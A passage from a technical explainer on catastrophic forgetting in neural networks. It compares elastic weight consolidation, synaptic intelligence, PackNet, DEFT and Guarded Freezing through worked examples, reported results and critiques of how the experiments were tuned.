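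The second test used Atari video games. The researchers drew ten games at random from 19 that a network could play at human level when trained on that game alone. A single network played one game for a long stretch before switching to another, and could return to the same game several times. Each game counted for up to 1 point, with 0 for random play and 1 for human level or better.

Ten separately trained networks should therefore score close to 10 in total. Without EWC, the single network's total stayed below 1, because it forgot each game while learning the next. With EWC, it learned several games but still scored less in total than ten separate networks.

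The experiment supplemented EWC with stored and replayed recent experience from each game, a few weights specific to each game, and a separate module that recognised which game the network was playing. The penalty protected a game only after the network had seen 20 million frames of it.

### Harder tests

Kemker and colleagues tested EWC on digits, photographs of 200 bird species and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. They scored each network's accuracy on everything it had learned so far relative to that of a network trained on all the data at once, so a score of 1 would mean no loss from learning in sequence.

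| Test | Ordinary training | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, shuffled differently each time | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Half the classes, then one new class at a time | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Birds then sounds, or sounds then birds | 0.600 | 0.913 |

The average for shuffled data combines very different results. EWC raised the score from 0.635 to 0.762 for birds but lowered it from 0.446 to 0.251 for sounds.

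EWC failed almost completely when new classes arrived one at a time. On the bird photographs, it learned none of the new species and kept only about a tenth of its accuracy on the original ones. A method that stored and replayed all the old training examples averaged 0.818 on this test.

EWC did best when the two tasks were very different. Kemker and colleagues suggest that it works well when tasks depend on different features, which would leave the new task plenty of weights that the old one hardly uses. If so, EWC uses an existing separation more than it creates one.

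### Scoring weights by their history or their effect on the output

Synaptic intelligence measures how much each weight helped to reduce the loss during training. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) multiply a weight's gradient by its movement at every step, which gives the weight's share of the change in loss. They add up the results over the whole task, reverse the sign so that a fall in loss counts as positive, and divide by the square of the weight's total movement. A weight that moved by 2 and accounted for a fall in loss of 6 scores 6/4, or 1.5. For a simple bowl-shaped loss in which weights don't interact, the score is half the curvature, so it should broadly agree with the Fisher information. Synaptic intelligence needs no separate pass over the old data, and on ten shuffled-digit tasks it worked about as well as EWC.

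*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) measures how much a small change to a weight would alter the network's output, whether or not the output is correct. It calculates how fast the squared length of the output vector changes with each weight, and averages the size of this gradient over inputs. The inputs need no labels, so they can be data the network receives in use. In four experiments, each with two image tasks, accuracy on the old task fell by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points with this method, 0.8 to 1.6 with EWC and 7.9 to 13.2 with ordinary fine-tuning.

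Aljundi and colleagues also tried scoring each weight by the average product of the activations of the two units it connects, which takes less computation and roughly measures how often the units fire together. Average forgetting was about 3% with this score, compared with 1% for the full method, so activity was a worse guide than sensitivity to which weights needed protecting.

Another of their experiments shows how to protect a rare skill. They trained a network on eight image tasks in turn, starting with flowers, but calculated the importance scores from a single flower species. By the end, accuracy had fallen by 2% on that species and 8% on flowers as a whole. More weights were free to change, so accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when the scores covered everything. Two other classes gave similar results.

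An engineer who can collect examples of a rare skill could therefore protect that skill without labelling the examples. The same experiment shows the risk of leaving a skill out of the sample.

Synaptic intelligence has a different weakness when training starts from an existing model. Aljundi and colleagues point out that some weights in such a model may already have good values and hardly move, so the method underestimates their importance even if the task depends on them.

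### What the penalty misses

EWC penalizes the change in each weight separately and ignores how the changes combine. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 weights, each with a Fisher information of 1. If training raises every weight by 0.1, the output rises by 10 and the squared-error loss rises by ½ × 10², or 50. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is only 100 × ½ × 0.1², or 0.5. If half the weights rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1, the output doesn't change, but the penalty is still 0.5.

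The usual defence of the simplified scores is that tracking every pair of weights would take far too much memory. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the scores by training a network on the game Breakout and adding random noise to its weights. The network played better when weights with high Fisher information received less noise than when all weights received the same amount.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues then added noise only where the Fisher information indicated that changes would have no effect. The network's score should have stayed the same, but it fell about as much as when the noise was only reduced for important weights. They conclude that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and think this is probably its main limitation.

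One possible cause is that the Fisher information describes only the effect of small changes from the old weights. For example, if a ReLU unit is inactive on every old input, the Fisher information is zero for all its weights, because changing them slightly has no effect on the output. New training can therefore raise the unit's bias without penalty. Once the bias is high enough, the unit fires on old inputs and can disrupt behaviours that never used it. No value of $\lambda$ prevents this, because $\lambda$ multiplies a Fisher information of zero.

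### Penalties that pile up

Another problem with EWC is that it counts earlier tasks more than once from the third task onwards, as Huszár (2017) shows in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe adding a penalty for each task, centred on the weights the network had at the end of that task. The weights at the end of task B already reflect the penalty for task A, so a penalty centred on them protects task A too.

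Suppose that task A's loss is lowest at $w = 0$ and task B's at $w = 1$, both with a curvature of 1, and that $\lambda = 1$. Training on B with A's penalty ends at 0.5, the best compromise. When task C begins, separate penalties pull the weight towards 0 for A and towards 0.5 for B. Their combined pull is towards 0.25, which favours task A even though both tasks matter equally.

Huszár proposes a single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher information summed over all earlier tasks. In the example, this pulls the weight towards 0.5, as it should. Its memory use also doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Huszár notes that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task could hide the bias in experiments.

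In *Reply to Huszár*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) defend their penalty as empirically valid. But van de Ven, as well as Aljundi and colleagues, used the single penalty in their experiments.

Even with the single penalty, the summed Fisher information can only grow, so the penalty holds weights more tightly with every task. If a weight has a Fisher information of 0.01 on each of ten tasks, its total is 0.1. With $\lambda = 100$, the next task would move that weight only 9% of the way to the value that is best for that task, compared with 50% after one task. This protects skills that many tasks share, but leaves less room to learn new ones.

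How quickly a network runs out of weights it can freely change depends on how many have high scores. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) reports that relatively few weights had high scores in an image network trained with EWC. After three batches of new data, only about one weight in a thousand had reached the cap that the researchers placed on the Fisher information.

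### Old data and the choice of λ

EWC needs old examples to calculate the Fisher information before training on the new task, but not during that training. The sample can be fairly small. In van de Ven's experiment with small photographs, using 500 old examples per task instead of all of them lowered final accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.6%.

A small sample is riskier for rare skills. A skill needed on one input in a thousand has about a 61% chance of being absent from 500 random examples. A weight used only for that skill would then get a Fisher information of zero, and therefore no protection.

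Tuning can also rely on old data. Kemker and colleagues report that EWC's creators kept validation data from earlier tasks and used it to limit forgetting while training on new ones. Kemker and colleagues did not allow this in their own tests, which may explain some of the weaker results. Choosing $\lambda$ raises a similar problem, because an engineer can't tell how much the network is forgetting without testing it on the old task.

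An engineer also cannot simply copy $\lambda$ from another paper. Van de Ven compared several ways of calculating the Fisher information and found that the best $\lambda$ could differ by orders of magnitude between them. Popular software libraries combine the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, although the definition requires squaring each example's gradient first. When the gradients are combined first, 1 and −1 cancel to zero, even though the model's output on both examples is sensitive to the weight.

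On an easy digit test, every version reached about 99% accuracy with its best $\lambda$. On the photographs, the batch shortcut was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the exact calculation. Van de Ven therefore recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula when computing time is short.

### Fisher information in work on language models

Van de Ven wrote in 2025 that a large proportion of studies on learning tasks in sequence still include EWC as a baseline. Synaptic intelligence is also still in use. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes a version that sets negative importance scores to zero, so that a new task can't reduce the protection built up by earlier ones.

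Some recent work on language models, including Merullo and colleagues' edit and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, uses the Fisher information to measure sensitivity, but without EWC's penalty on each weight. Chavan and colleagues protected singular directions without using the Fisher information.

EWC's memory and compute requirements are one reason to prefer such alternatives. It must store an old value and a Fisher value for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 14 billion extra numbers, or 28 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The exact Fisher calculation also needs a separate gradient for every possible output, which for a language model means every token in its vocabulary. Merullo and colleagues avoided this by sampling outputs from the model's own predictions.

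An engineer fine-tuning someone else's model may not have its original training text, and would then have to calculate the Fisher information from a substitute. The penalty would protect the skills the model uses on the substitute text.

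## Freezing high-capacity neurons and retraining the rest

Elastic weight consolidation lets every weight change but penalises changes to some weights more than others. A stricter approach freezes part of the network and trains the rest without restriction. In July 2026, Mobahi and Bartlett proposed such a method, called DEFT (Dispersed Elastic Fine-Tuning). It splits a network's neurons into a core that keeps the old skills and a slack that learns new ones. The core consists of "major" neurons, which have high capacity compared with others in their layer. The capacity scores come from HOPE, their framework for compressing networks. DEFT assumes that neurons that can be deleted with little harm to the network are also safe to retrain.

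### PackNet, an earlier method that freezes weights

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, had already combined pruning with freezing. They trained a network on one task, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, and briefly retrained the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy. They then froze those weights permanently and trained the zeroed weights on a second task. The network could use the frozen weights for the second task, but training could not change them. Pruning the second task's weights freed some for a third task.

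They started with a network trained on ImageNet, then trained it to classify birds, cars and flowers as well. The table gives error rates for the version that pruned 75% of the available weights each time.

| Task | Only a new output layer trained | PackNet | A separate network for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
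| Flowers | 20.50% | 9.75% | 8.65% |

All the accuracy lost on ImageNet was lost in the first round of pruning. Learning later tasks didn't reduce it further, because a stored mask switches off the weights trained for those tasks whenever the network performs the old one. The drawback is that someone has to tell the network which task each input belongs to. Mallya and Lazebnik also tried pruning whole filters, the image-network equivalent of neurons, which would have let one network handle all the tasks at once. But they could not remove enough filters to fit several tasks without losing significant accuracy.

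Sokar, Mocanu and Pechenizkiy (2021), in *Avoiding Forgetting and Allowing Forward Transfer in Continual Learning via Sparse Networks*, explain that freezing weights is not enough when no mask is available, because weights from different tasks lead into the same neurons. For example, if a frozen weight contributes 0.8 to a ReLU neuron on some old input and a weight trained later contributes −1.5, the sum is negative and the neuron outputs zero, even though the frozen weight has not changed.

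Their own method therefore freezes whole neurons. A frozen neuron can send signals to neurons that are still learning, but it receives no new connections. DEFT uses the same one-way rule but chooses the neurons differently.

### Why weight size is a poor guide

PackNet keeps the largest weights, but a weight's size depends partly on arbitrary scaling. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, adds a second kind of arbitrary scaling to the rescaling of ReLU neurons described earlier.

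Batch normalisation acts on a neuron's weighted sum before the activation function. It subtracts the sum's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. If all the incoming weights double, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and the division cancels the change. Two neurons can therefore compute the same thing even if one's incoming weights are a hundred times larger.

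HOPE avoids both problems by scoring what the neuron does. It treats neuron $i$ as a function that takes an input $x$ and returns the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the next layer:

$$f_i(x) = \psi(y_i(x))\,w_{\text{out},i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the normalised sum, $\psi$ is the activation function and $w_{\text{out},i}$ is the list of outgoing weights. Mobahi and Bartlett place these functions in a Hilbert space, where functions have lengths and angles as ordinary vectors do. The length of $f_i$, which is the neuron's capacity, is the root mean square size of its contribution. The angle between two neurons' functions shows whether their contributions are similar.

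### Estimating capacity without data

Capacity is an average over inputs, so measuring it would normally require running data through the network. HOPE takes a shortcut for networks with batch normalisation. After the scale and shift, a neuron's sum has mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $|\gamma|$ over the training data. If the sum also follows a normal distribution, these two numbers determine the mean squared activation of a ReLU neuron:

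$$\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)^2] = (\gamma^2+\beta^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right) + \beta|\gamma|\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\gamma|}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve there. Capacity is the square root of this average times the length of the outgoing weights. With $\gamma = 1$ and outgoing weights of length 1, the formula gives:

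| Shift β | Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.707 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.274 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.076 |

The argument for a normal distribution is that the sum has many inputs, and sums of many roughly independent numbers tend towards a bell curve. The independence assumption seems least likely to hold for a neuron that detects something rare, because the inputs it depends on may all be strong together on a few examples and weak on the rest.

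Suppose that such a neuron's sum, before the scale and shift, is 9.95 on 1% of inputs and about −0.1 on the others. This sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as batch normalisation requires. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -2$, the neuron's activation is 7.95 on the rare inputs and 0 on the others. If its outgoing weights have length 1, its true capacity is 7.95 × √0.01, or 0.795. The shortcut formula gives 0.076, less than a tenth of that, so it could rank a strong detector of a rare feature among the weakest neurons in its layer.

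Mobahi and Bartlett think a data-free score is better for rare features, because a score based on a finite sample may neglect them. They cite Hooker and colleagues' pruning study, but it scored weights by size, which doesn't involve a data sample either. Batch-normalisation statistics are averages over the training data, so they too give little weight to rare inputs.

Measuring capacity in networks without batch normalisation, which include most language models, requires one pass over a small batch of data. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) measures capacity this way, from real activations, so it doesn't need to assume that they follow a bell curve. The batch must still contain the rare inputs.

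### The cost of removing a neuron

HOPE does not compare capacities directly across a network, because early layers often have larger ones than later layers. It divides a neuron's capacity $c_i$ by the capacity that would remain in its layer:

$$\text{cost}_i = \frac{N c_i}{E - c_i}$$

$N$ is the number of neurons still in the layer and $E$ is the sum of their capacities. If all the neurons in a wide layer have the same capacity, the penalty for removing any one of them is about 1. The penalty grows without limit as the layer's remaining capacity approaches zero, which makes the compression less likely to delete a whole layer.

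Mobahi and Bartlett derive this formula from general requirements rather than from the network's errors. One requirement is that multiplying all the capacities in a layer by the same number should not change the cost. A low cost means that the neuron contributes little compared with the rest of its layer, but the network may still need that contribution to get an answer right.

In the earlier three-unit example, the capacities add up to 0.611. The penalty for removing unit A is 3 × 0.095 / (0.611 − 0.095), or about 0.55.

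| Unit | Active on | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.095 | 0.55 |
| B | 10% | 0.316 | 3.2 |
| C | 1% | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Unit A fires most often, but removing it does the least damage, so it would be the first to count as slack. Aguilar mentions an earlier method, by Golkar, Kagan and Cho, that protects neurons with a high mean activation. That method would protect A first, since A's mean activation is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for B and 0.01 for C.

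### Merging duplicates

Networks often spread one feature over several neurons that respond to the same inputs and send similar signals. Each may have high capacity, so freezing by capacity alone would lock them all in place. HOPE can replace such a pair with a single "parent" neuron $f_p$. The cost depends on how far the parent is from the two neurons it replaces:

$$\text{cost}_{ij} = \frac{N\sqrt{\lVert f_i-f_p\rVert^2+\lVert f_j-f_p\rVert^2}}{E-c_i-c_j+c_p}$$

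HOPE picks a parent that makes this cost small, using approximations to keep the calculation fast. DEFT then freezes the parent and adds the leftover neuron to the slack.

If $f_i$ and $f_j$ both equal $f$, the best parent is also $f$, and the formula gives merging a penalty of zero, even though the two neurons together sent $2f$ to the next layer and the parent sends only $f$. Deleting one of the duplicates would leave the same network, but the pruning formula gives that a positive penalty. Doubling the parent's outgoing weights would preserve the signal.

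Merging seems to have mattered little. Aguilar repeated DEFT's main experiment without merging and measured 52.09% accuracy on the old task, compared with the 52.14% that Mobahi and Bartlett report. Accuracy on the new task was about one percentage point higher.

### How DEFT builds and protects the core

The full method has four steps:

1. Compress the network one step at a time, always choosing the pruning or merger that costs least for the number of parameters it saves. Whenever a neuron goes, record its cost at that moment.
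2. Set a threshold at a chosen percentile of the recorded costs. Neurons at or above the threshold form the core, and the rest, which return with their original weights, form the slack.
3. Cut every connection that runs from a slack neuron into a core neuron.
4. Train on the new task, changing only the slack neurons and a new output layer.

The percentile sets the share of neurons that may learn. At the 60th percentile, roughly 60% of the neurons are slack and 40% are core. Mobahi and Bartlett tried the 60th, 40th, 30th and 20th percentiles but do not say which their search selected, so readers cannot tell how much of the network DEFT froze.

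Recording costs during compression can also rank a neuron above one with higher capacity. Suppose a layer has three neurons with capacities of 0.9, 1 and 10. Compression first removes the neuron with capacity 0.9, at a cost of 3 × 0.9 / 11, or 0.245. It then removes the neuron with capacity 1, at a cost of only 2 × 1 / 10, or 0.2, because the layer now has fewer neurons. With a threshold between 0.2 and 0.245, DEFT would freeze the neuron with capacity 0.9 and retrain the one with capacity 1. The paper's step-by-step listing of the algorithm compares capacities with the threshold directly, which would avoid this reversal but lose the adjustment for differences between layers.

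A weight belongs to the neuron it leads into, so there are four cases:

| Connection | Before new training | During new training |
|---|---|---|
| Core to core | kept | frozen |
| Core to slack | kept | trainable |
| Slack to slack | kept | trainable |
| Slack to core | set to zero | stays at zero |

In the report, isolation means cutting the connections from slack neurons to core neurons. Suppose a core neuron receives 0.9 from other core neurons and 0.05 from a slack neuron with an activation of 1 and a connection weight of 0.05. If training on the new task raises the slack neuron's activation to 40, it sends 2.0, more than twice the input from the other core neurons. Cutting the connection beforehand removes only 0.05 from the core neuron's input and prevents later changes in the slack neuron from affecting it. Slack neurons still receive input from core neurons, so the new task can build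 on old features.

### What the proofs guarantee

Mobahi and Bartlett prove that the core stays fixed while the slack trains. Core neurons in the first layer receive the network's input through frozen weights, so they respond to each old input as before. Core neurons in the next layer receive signals only from those neurons, also through frozen weights, so their responses do not change either. The same argument applies to every later layer.

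The proof assumes that slack signals have no other way into the core. Residual connections in transformers can provide one, which limits how far the guarantee extends to language models. The proof also requires the normalisation statistics to stay fixed, but they drift towards the new data during training, so the researchers restored the old ones before testing the old task.

A second proof limits the damage done by the cuts themselves. If each slack neuron in a layer has a capacity of at most $\tau$, and the layer has $n$ of them, the cuts change the core's incoming signal by at most

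$$n\tau$$

measured as a root mean square over inputs. With 300 slack neurons and a threshold of 0.05, the limit is 15. The actual change may be much smaller, because the limit allows for the worst case, in which all the missing signals point the same way.

This limit is less reassuring for rare behaviours. In the three-unit example, unit C has a capacity of 0.2 but contributes 2 whenever it is active. If C were slack and fed a core neuron, cutting it would change the signal by 0.2 on this measure but by 2 on the inputs that need it. For a neuron active on a share $p$ of inputs, the typical change on those inputs is

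$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{p}}$$

so a neuron with the same capacity that was active on one input in ten thousand would contribute 20.

The proofs also don't bound the loss of accuracy. Mobahi and Bartlett define the total distortion as the sum of the layers' distortions, each divided by the capacity of the core it affects. A small total does not guarantee a small error in the final output, because later layers can amplify an early error. Even a small output error can change an answer that had a narrow margin.

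Together, the proofs imply that DEFT's forgetting happens almost entirely before the new training begins. When DEFT makes the cuts, the old task loses the slack neurons' contribution but keeps whatever the core can still do. Measuring how much performance drops when the slack neurons are removed therefore makes some sense here, because DEFT does remove them from the old task. PackNet also loses accuracy at the start, but it retrains the surviving weights on the old task before freezing them. DEFT skips this retraining, which would need old data.

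### From photographs to street numbers

The main experiment used a small eight-layer image network. Mobahi and Bartlett trained it on 20 classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, then fine-tuned it to read digits from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The 20 classes came from four randomly chosen groups of related classes, and they averaged the results over 20 different draws.

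| Method | Accuracy on digits (new) | Accuracy on photographs (old) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFT | 89.79% | 52.14% | 65.82 |
| Train only a new output layer | 36.11% | 63.13% | 45.79 |
| Train everything | 94.09% | 7.52% | 13.88 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 93.94% | 6.74% | 12.54 |
| Train only normalisation scales and shifts, plus a new output layer | 81.91% | 5.44% | 10.18 |

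The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a method scores well only if it does well on both tasks. Random guessing among 20 classes would give 5% accuracy on the photographs, so the last three methods preserved almost none of the network's skill at the old task.

Training only the output layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and the researchers restored the original output layer before testing old skills. The 63.13% old-task accuracy for this method should therefore equal the network's accuracy before it learned digits. Compared with that baseline, DEFT lost 11 percentage points on the old task, and it scored about four points lower than full training on the new one.

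This is a good result for a network that keeps no old examples for replay. But to test the fine-tuned network on the photographs, Mobahi and Bartlett restored the original output layer, blocked its connections from slack neurons and put back the old normalisation statistics. For digits, the network would need its new output layer and the new statistics. Using both skills would therefore require identifying the task for each input. They criticise PackNet for requiring this and present DEFT as a way to avoid it, but their own test has the same requirement.

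Restoring the old statistics may also have favoured DEFT. They still fit a frozen core neuron because its weights and inputs have not changed. They no longer fit after full fine-tuning or elastic weight consolidation, because the neurons' sums have new means and standard deviations even on old photographs. The statistics from digit training might fit no better. Recalculating the statistics on old photographs with the new weights would show how much of the apparent forgetting came from this mismatch.

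### How the other methods were tuned

For every method, the researchers chose the settings with the best harmonic mean on held-out photographs and digits. DEFT's scores do not require old data, but choosing its percentile and learning rate this way required that data.

They tuned the settings on only the first of the 20 scenarios and reused them for the others. The tuning runs used only 1,000 digit images, while the final experiments used the full training set, which is more than fifty times as large. This is risky for methods that let old weights change, because a learning rate that does little damage over 1,000 images can do much more damage over fifty times as many updates. DEFT's core is frozen, so the shortcut probably hurt it less. Aguilar later found that fine-tuning the whole network at a much lower learning rate preserved far more of the old task.

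The result for elastic weight consolidation looks especially doubtful. It kept slightly less of the old task than unrestricted training, which suggests that the penalty had hardly any effect. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50 and calculated the Fisher information from the correct label of each training image. Fisher information calculated this way becomes very small once a network fits its training images well.

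Suppose a network chooses between two labels and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the correct label's score is 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. The exact Fisher information, which averages over both labels, is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. A penalty that uses the squared gradient would therefore need a strength about a hundred times higher to give the same protection. Van de Ven found that the best strength can vary by orders of magnitude between versions of the calculation, so a limit of 50 looks low. Without results at higher strengths, the table doesn't show that DEFT beats a well-tuned version of the older method.

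The experiment also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen cores of the same size, which would show how much DEFT's choice of neurons contributes separately from the freezing and the cut connections. Aguilar later ran this control.

### Is a low-capacity neuron spare?

DEFT treats a low-capacity neuron as spare, but its capacity may be low only because the network rarely uses it. A neuron active on 1% of inputs must contribute 10 when active to match the capacity of one that contributes 1 on every input, and a neuron active on one input in ten thousand must contribute 100. The normal-distribution shortcut may further lower the estimated capacity of rarely used neurons.

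The training method may widen the gap. When training on the photographs, Mobahi and Bartlett added a penalty of 0.0005 times the square of each weight and normalisation scale, to shrink any that the loss did not keep large. The loss counteracts this shrinkage less strongly for rarely used neurons.

Suppose that a neuron's ideal scale is 1 and that only a share $p$ of inputs depends on it. If the error on those inputs is half the squared distance from the ideal, training minimises

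$$\frac{p}{2}(\gamma-1)^2 + 0.0005\,\gamma^2$$

The best scale is then

$$\gamma = \frac{p}{p+0.001}$$

| Share of inputs that need the neuron | Scale after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 0.01% | 0.09 |

The penalty barely affects a neuron used on 1% of inputs but cuts the scale of one used on 0.01% by nine tenths. The second neuron would then look unneeded even though it was doing something useful. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation shows that a neuron can have low capacity because it is rarely used.

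HOPE's compression results give some support for using capacity to measure a neuron's average importance. On ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, deleting neurons in HOPE's order preserved accuracy better than deleting them by three simpler rules based on weight sizes or normalisation scales. But the comparison did not include random deletion, and it measured only overall accuracy.

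The experiment with photographs and digits could not answer the question either. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in every class, so none of the 20 classes was rare. The paper also reports only their average accuracy, so the 11 points that DEFT lost could have come evenly from all 20 classes or mostly from a few.

As with Allred and Roy's digits, a better test would make one class rare. Here it should measure that class's accuracy before the cuts, after the cuts and after the new training. If accuracy on the rare class collapsed as soon as the connections were cut, while accuracy on the others barely changed, the network had been using those spare connections to recognise the rare class.

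Adding more examples of a known rare skill to the sample, as suggested earlier for curvature, would also raise the capacity of the units that carry that skill. If unit C's inputs made up half of the sample instead of 1%, its capacity would rise from 0.2 to 2 × √0.5, or about 1.4, well above that of the other two units. HOPE's data-free version does not allow this adjustment, because it relies on stored statistics that describe the original mix of training data.

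## Why a frozen neuron may still lose its function

A neuron's output depends on its inputs as well as its weights, so a frozen neuron can lose its function if training changes the neurons that feed it. DEFT prevents this by cutting the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones. In September 2026, Aguilar tested how much those cuts matter and proposed a method called Guarded Freezing. It uses one score to choose what to freeze when an engineer can make the cuts, and a different score when the network's design prevents them.

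### How changed inputs reach a frozen neuron

A frozen neuron can lose its function through input drift, which happens when training changes the outputs of the neurons that feed it. Suppose a trainable neuron T feeds a frozen ReLU neuron F through a weight of 2, and F has a bias of −1. On some old input, T outputs 1, so F's sum is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and F outputs 1. Training on a new task then lowers T's output on that input to 0.4. F's sum falls to 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so F outputs 0.

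In a simple convolutional network, an engineer can stop the drift by deleting the connection from T to F before training, so that F receives signals only from other frozen neurons. Golkar, Kagan and Cho used this method in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning* (2019), seven years before DEFT. They called the connections from free neurons into frozen ones "interference weights".

The cuts don't affect the old task if the free neurons were always silent on it. But Golkar and colleagues also freed some neurons that were slightly active, as long as validation accuracy stayed within a margin, generally between 0.05% and 2%. They ranked neurons by average activation, so rarely active ones tended to be freed first. With a 2% margin, the network could entirely lose a skill needed on 1% of inputs.

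Transformers don't allow such clean cuts, because their layers communicate through the residual stream. Before rescaling, the input to a neuron in block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k<\ell}(A_k + M_k) + A_\ell$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting list of numbers, and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are what the attention and feed-forward (MLP) parts of block $k$ add to it. If frozen parts contribute 0.9 to one number and trainable parts contribute 0.3, the neuron receives the sum, 1.2, through a single weight. Deleting that weight to remove the trainable 0.3 would also remove the frozen 0.9. The model also divides the list by its overall size before it reaches the neuron, so a change to one number rescales all the others.

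Aguilar measured where the drift came from in a language model with a frozen core. Attention accounted for about 49% and trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%. The frozen neurons accounted for the other 24%, because their outputs had changed and fed into later layers. Freezing attention alongside the core removed more than half of the core's loss on old tasks. Guarded Freezing therefore freezes all the attention weights in a transformer before choosing what else to freeze.

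### Repeating the DEFT experiment with two more controls

For networks where the cuts are possible, Aguilar scores neurons by "removal-value":

$$\Phi_i = \frac{N c_i}{E - c_i}$$

This is HOPE's cost of removing a neuron, where $c_i$ is the neuron's capacity, $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $E$ is their total capacity. DEFT records the cost as it deletes neurons one by one, whereas removal-value calculates every neuron's cost in the intact layer. Removal-value always ranks the neurons within a layer by capacity. In the earlier example, capacities of 0.9, 1 and 10 give values of 0.245, 0.275 and 15.8. In a wide layer, removal-value also approximates a neuron's average cost over all the orders in which neurons could be removed.

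Aguilar repeated the switch from photographs to house numbers on VGG-8, the same type of eight-layer network, in 20 scenarios (four random seeds with each of five draws of photograph classes). One new control froze a random core of the same size. The other, "gentle fine-tuning", trained the whole network at a learning rate of 0.0005, a twentieth of the rate used with the frozen cores. Every method reached about 81% accuracy on digits, so the table gives only accuracy on the old photographs. Before learning digits, the network scored about 63% on these photographs.

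| Core | 40% frozen, cuts made | 40% frozen, no cuts | 70% frozen, cuts made | 70% frozen, no cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.03% | 7.36% | 8.69% | 6.99% |
| DEFT | 13.88% | 6.21% | 52.11% | 5.08% |
| Removal-value | 18.54% | 6.67% | 57.33% | 5.58% |

Gentle fine-tuning kept 32.56%, more than twice as much as DEFT with 40% of neurons frozen, and it needed no scores, frozen neurons or cuts. With 70% frozen, DEFT was clearly better, keeping 52.11%. That is almost the same as the 52.14% in the original paper, which suggests that Mobahi and Bartlett also froze about 70% of the network, although they don't report the figure.

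The choice of neurons matters a great deal once the connections are cut. An isolated core doesn't change during training, so comparing cores is in effect a pruning test. A random 70% of the neurons could barely recognise the photographs on their own, while the 70% with the highest removal-value lost less than six percentage points.

Without the cuts, the advantage over random selection disappeared. But all six connected cores scored between 5% and 7.4%, where guessing among 20 classes gives 5%, so there was almost no old skill left for a better selection to preserve. These cores were trained at the high learning rate. Training them at 0.0005 would be a fairer test of whether selection helps without isolation, because fine-tuning at that rate left plenty of old skill to compare.

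In a second experiment, both the old and new tasks used photographs. Removal-value again beat random cores, by 27 to 30 points on the harmonic mean of old and new accuracy. It led DEFT by only one or two points when the methods had learned the new task equally well, which is too little to distinguish from noise. The evidence for choosing neurons by capacity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that removal-value does this better than DEFT.

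### Scoring a weight by the disturbance it could cause

When training can still change the inputs to frozen neurons, Aguilar scores each weight by how much changing it would disturb the rest of the network. This score, called "drift-value", applies to individual weights rather than whole neurons.

In a layer that computes $y = Wx$, changing the weight $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$ changes output $y_i$ by $\delta x_j$, regardless of the size of the existing weight. If later weights multiply this change by a gain $r_i$, it becomes $\delta r_i x_j$.

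Training changes many weights at once, so the squared total disturbance includes products of different weights' effects. If the updates have independent signs, these products average to zero, leaving a separate term for each weight:

$$\delta^2\, r_i^2\, x_j^2$$

Adam's rescaling of gradients makes updates roughly equal in size. Treating them as exactly equal means $\delta^2$ can be dropped, because it no longer affects the ranking. The last step averages the gain and the input separately over a sample of text:

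$$\pi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[r_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

The method freezes the weights with the highest scores. Calculating the scores takes one pass of text through the model and no gradients, whereas Fisher information needs gradients of the loss. The drawback is that the gain covers only the neuron's activation function and its outgoing weights, so the score doesn't measure whether later layers use the result.

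Averaging the gain and the input separately could be a serious problem for rare behaviours. In the earlier three-unit example, suppose the input to a unit's incoming weight is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The gain is then the outgoing weight when the unit is active and 0 otherwise.

| Unit | Active on | Outgoing weight | Gain and input averaged together | Averaged separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
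| A | 90% | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.0081 |
| B | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | 1% | 2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

Separate averaging counts unit C's rarity twice, which cuts its score a hundredfold and moves it from second place to last. For a unit's outgoing weights, drift-value is the mean squared activation, which also ranks C last. Training could therefore change both C's incoming and outgoing weights.

Aguilar also tested a version that averages the two. It did not beat both Fisher information and another published score at preserving old skills, but the test used common skills, where the two ways of averaging should differ least.

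### Teaching language models 150 invented facts

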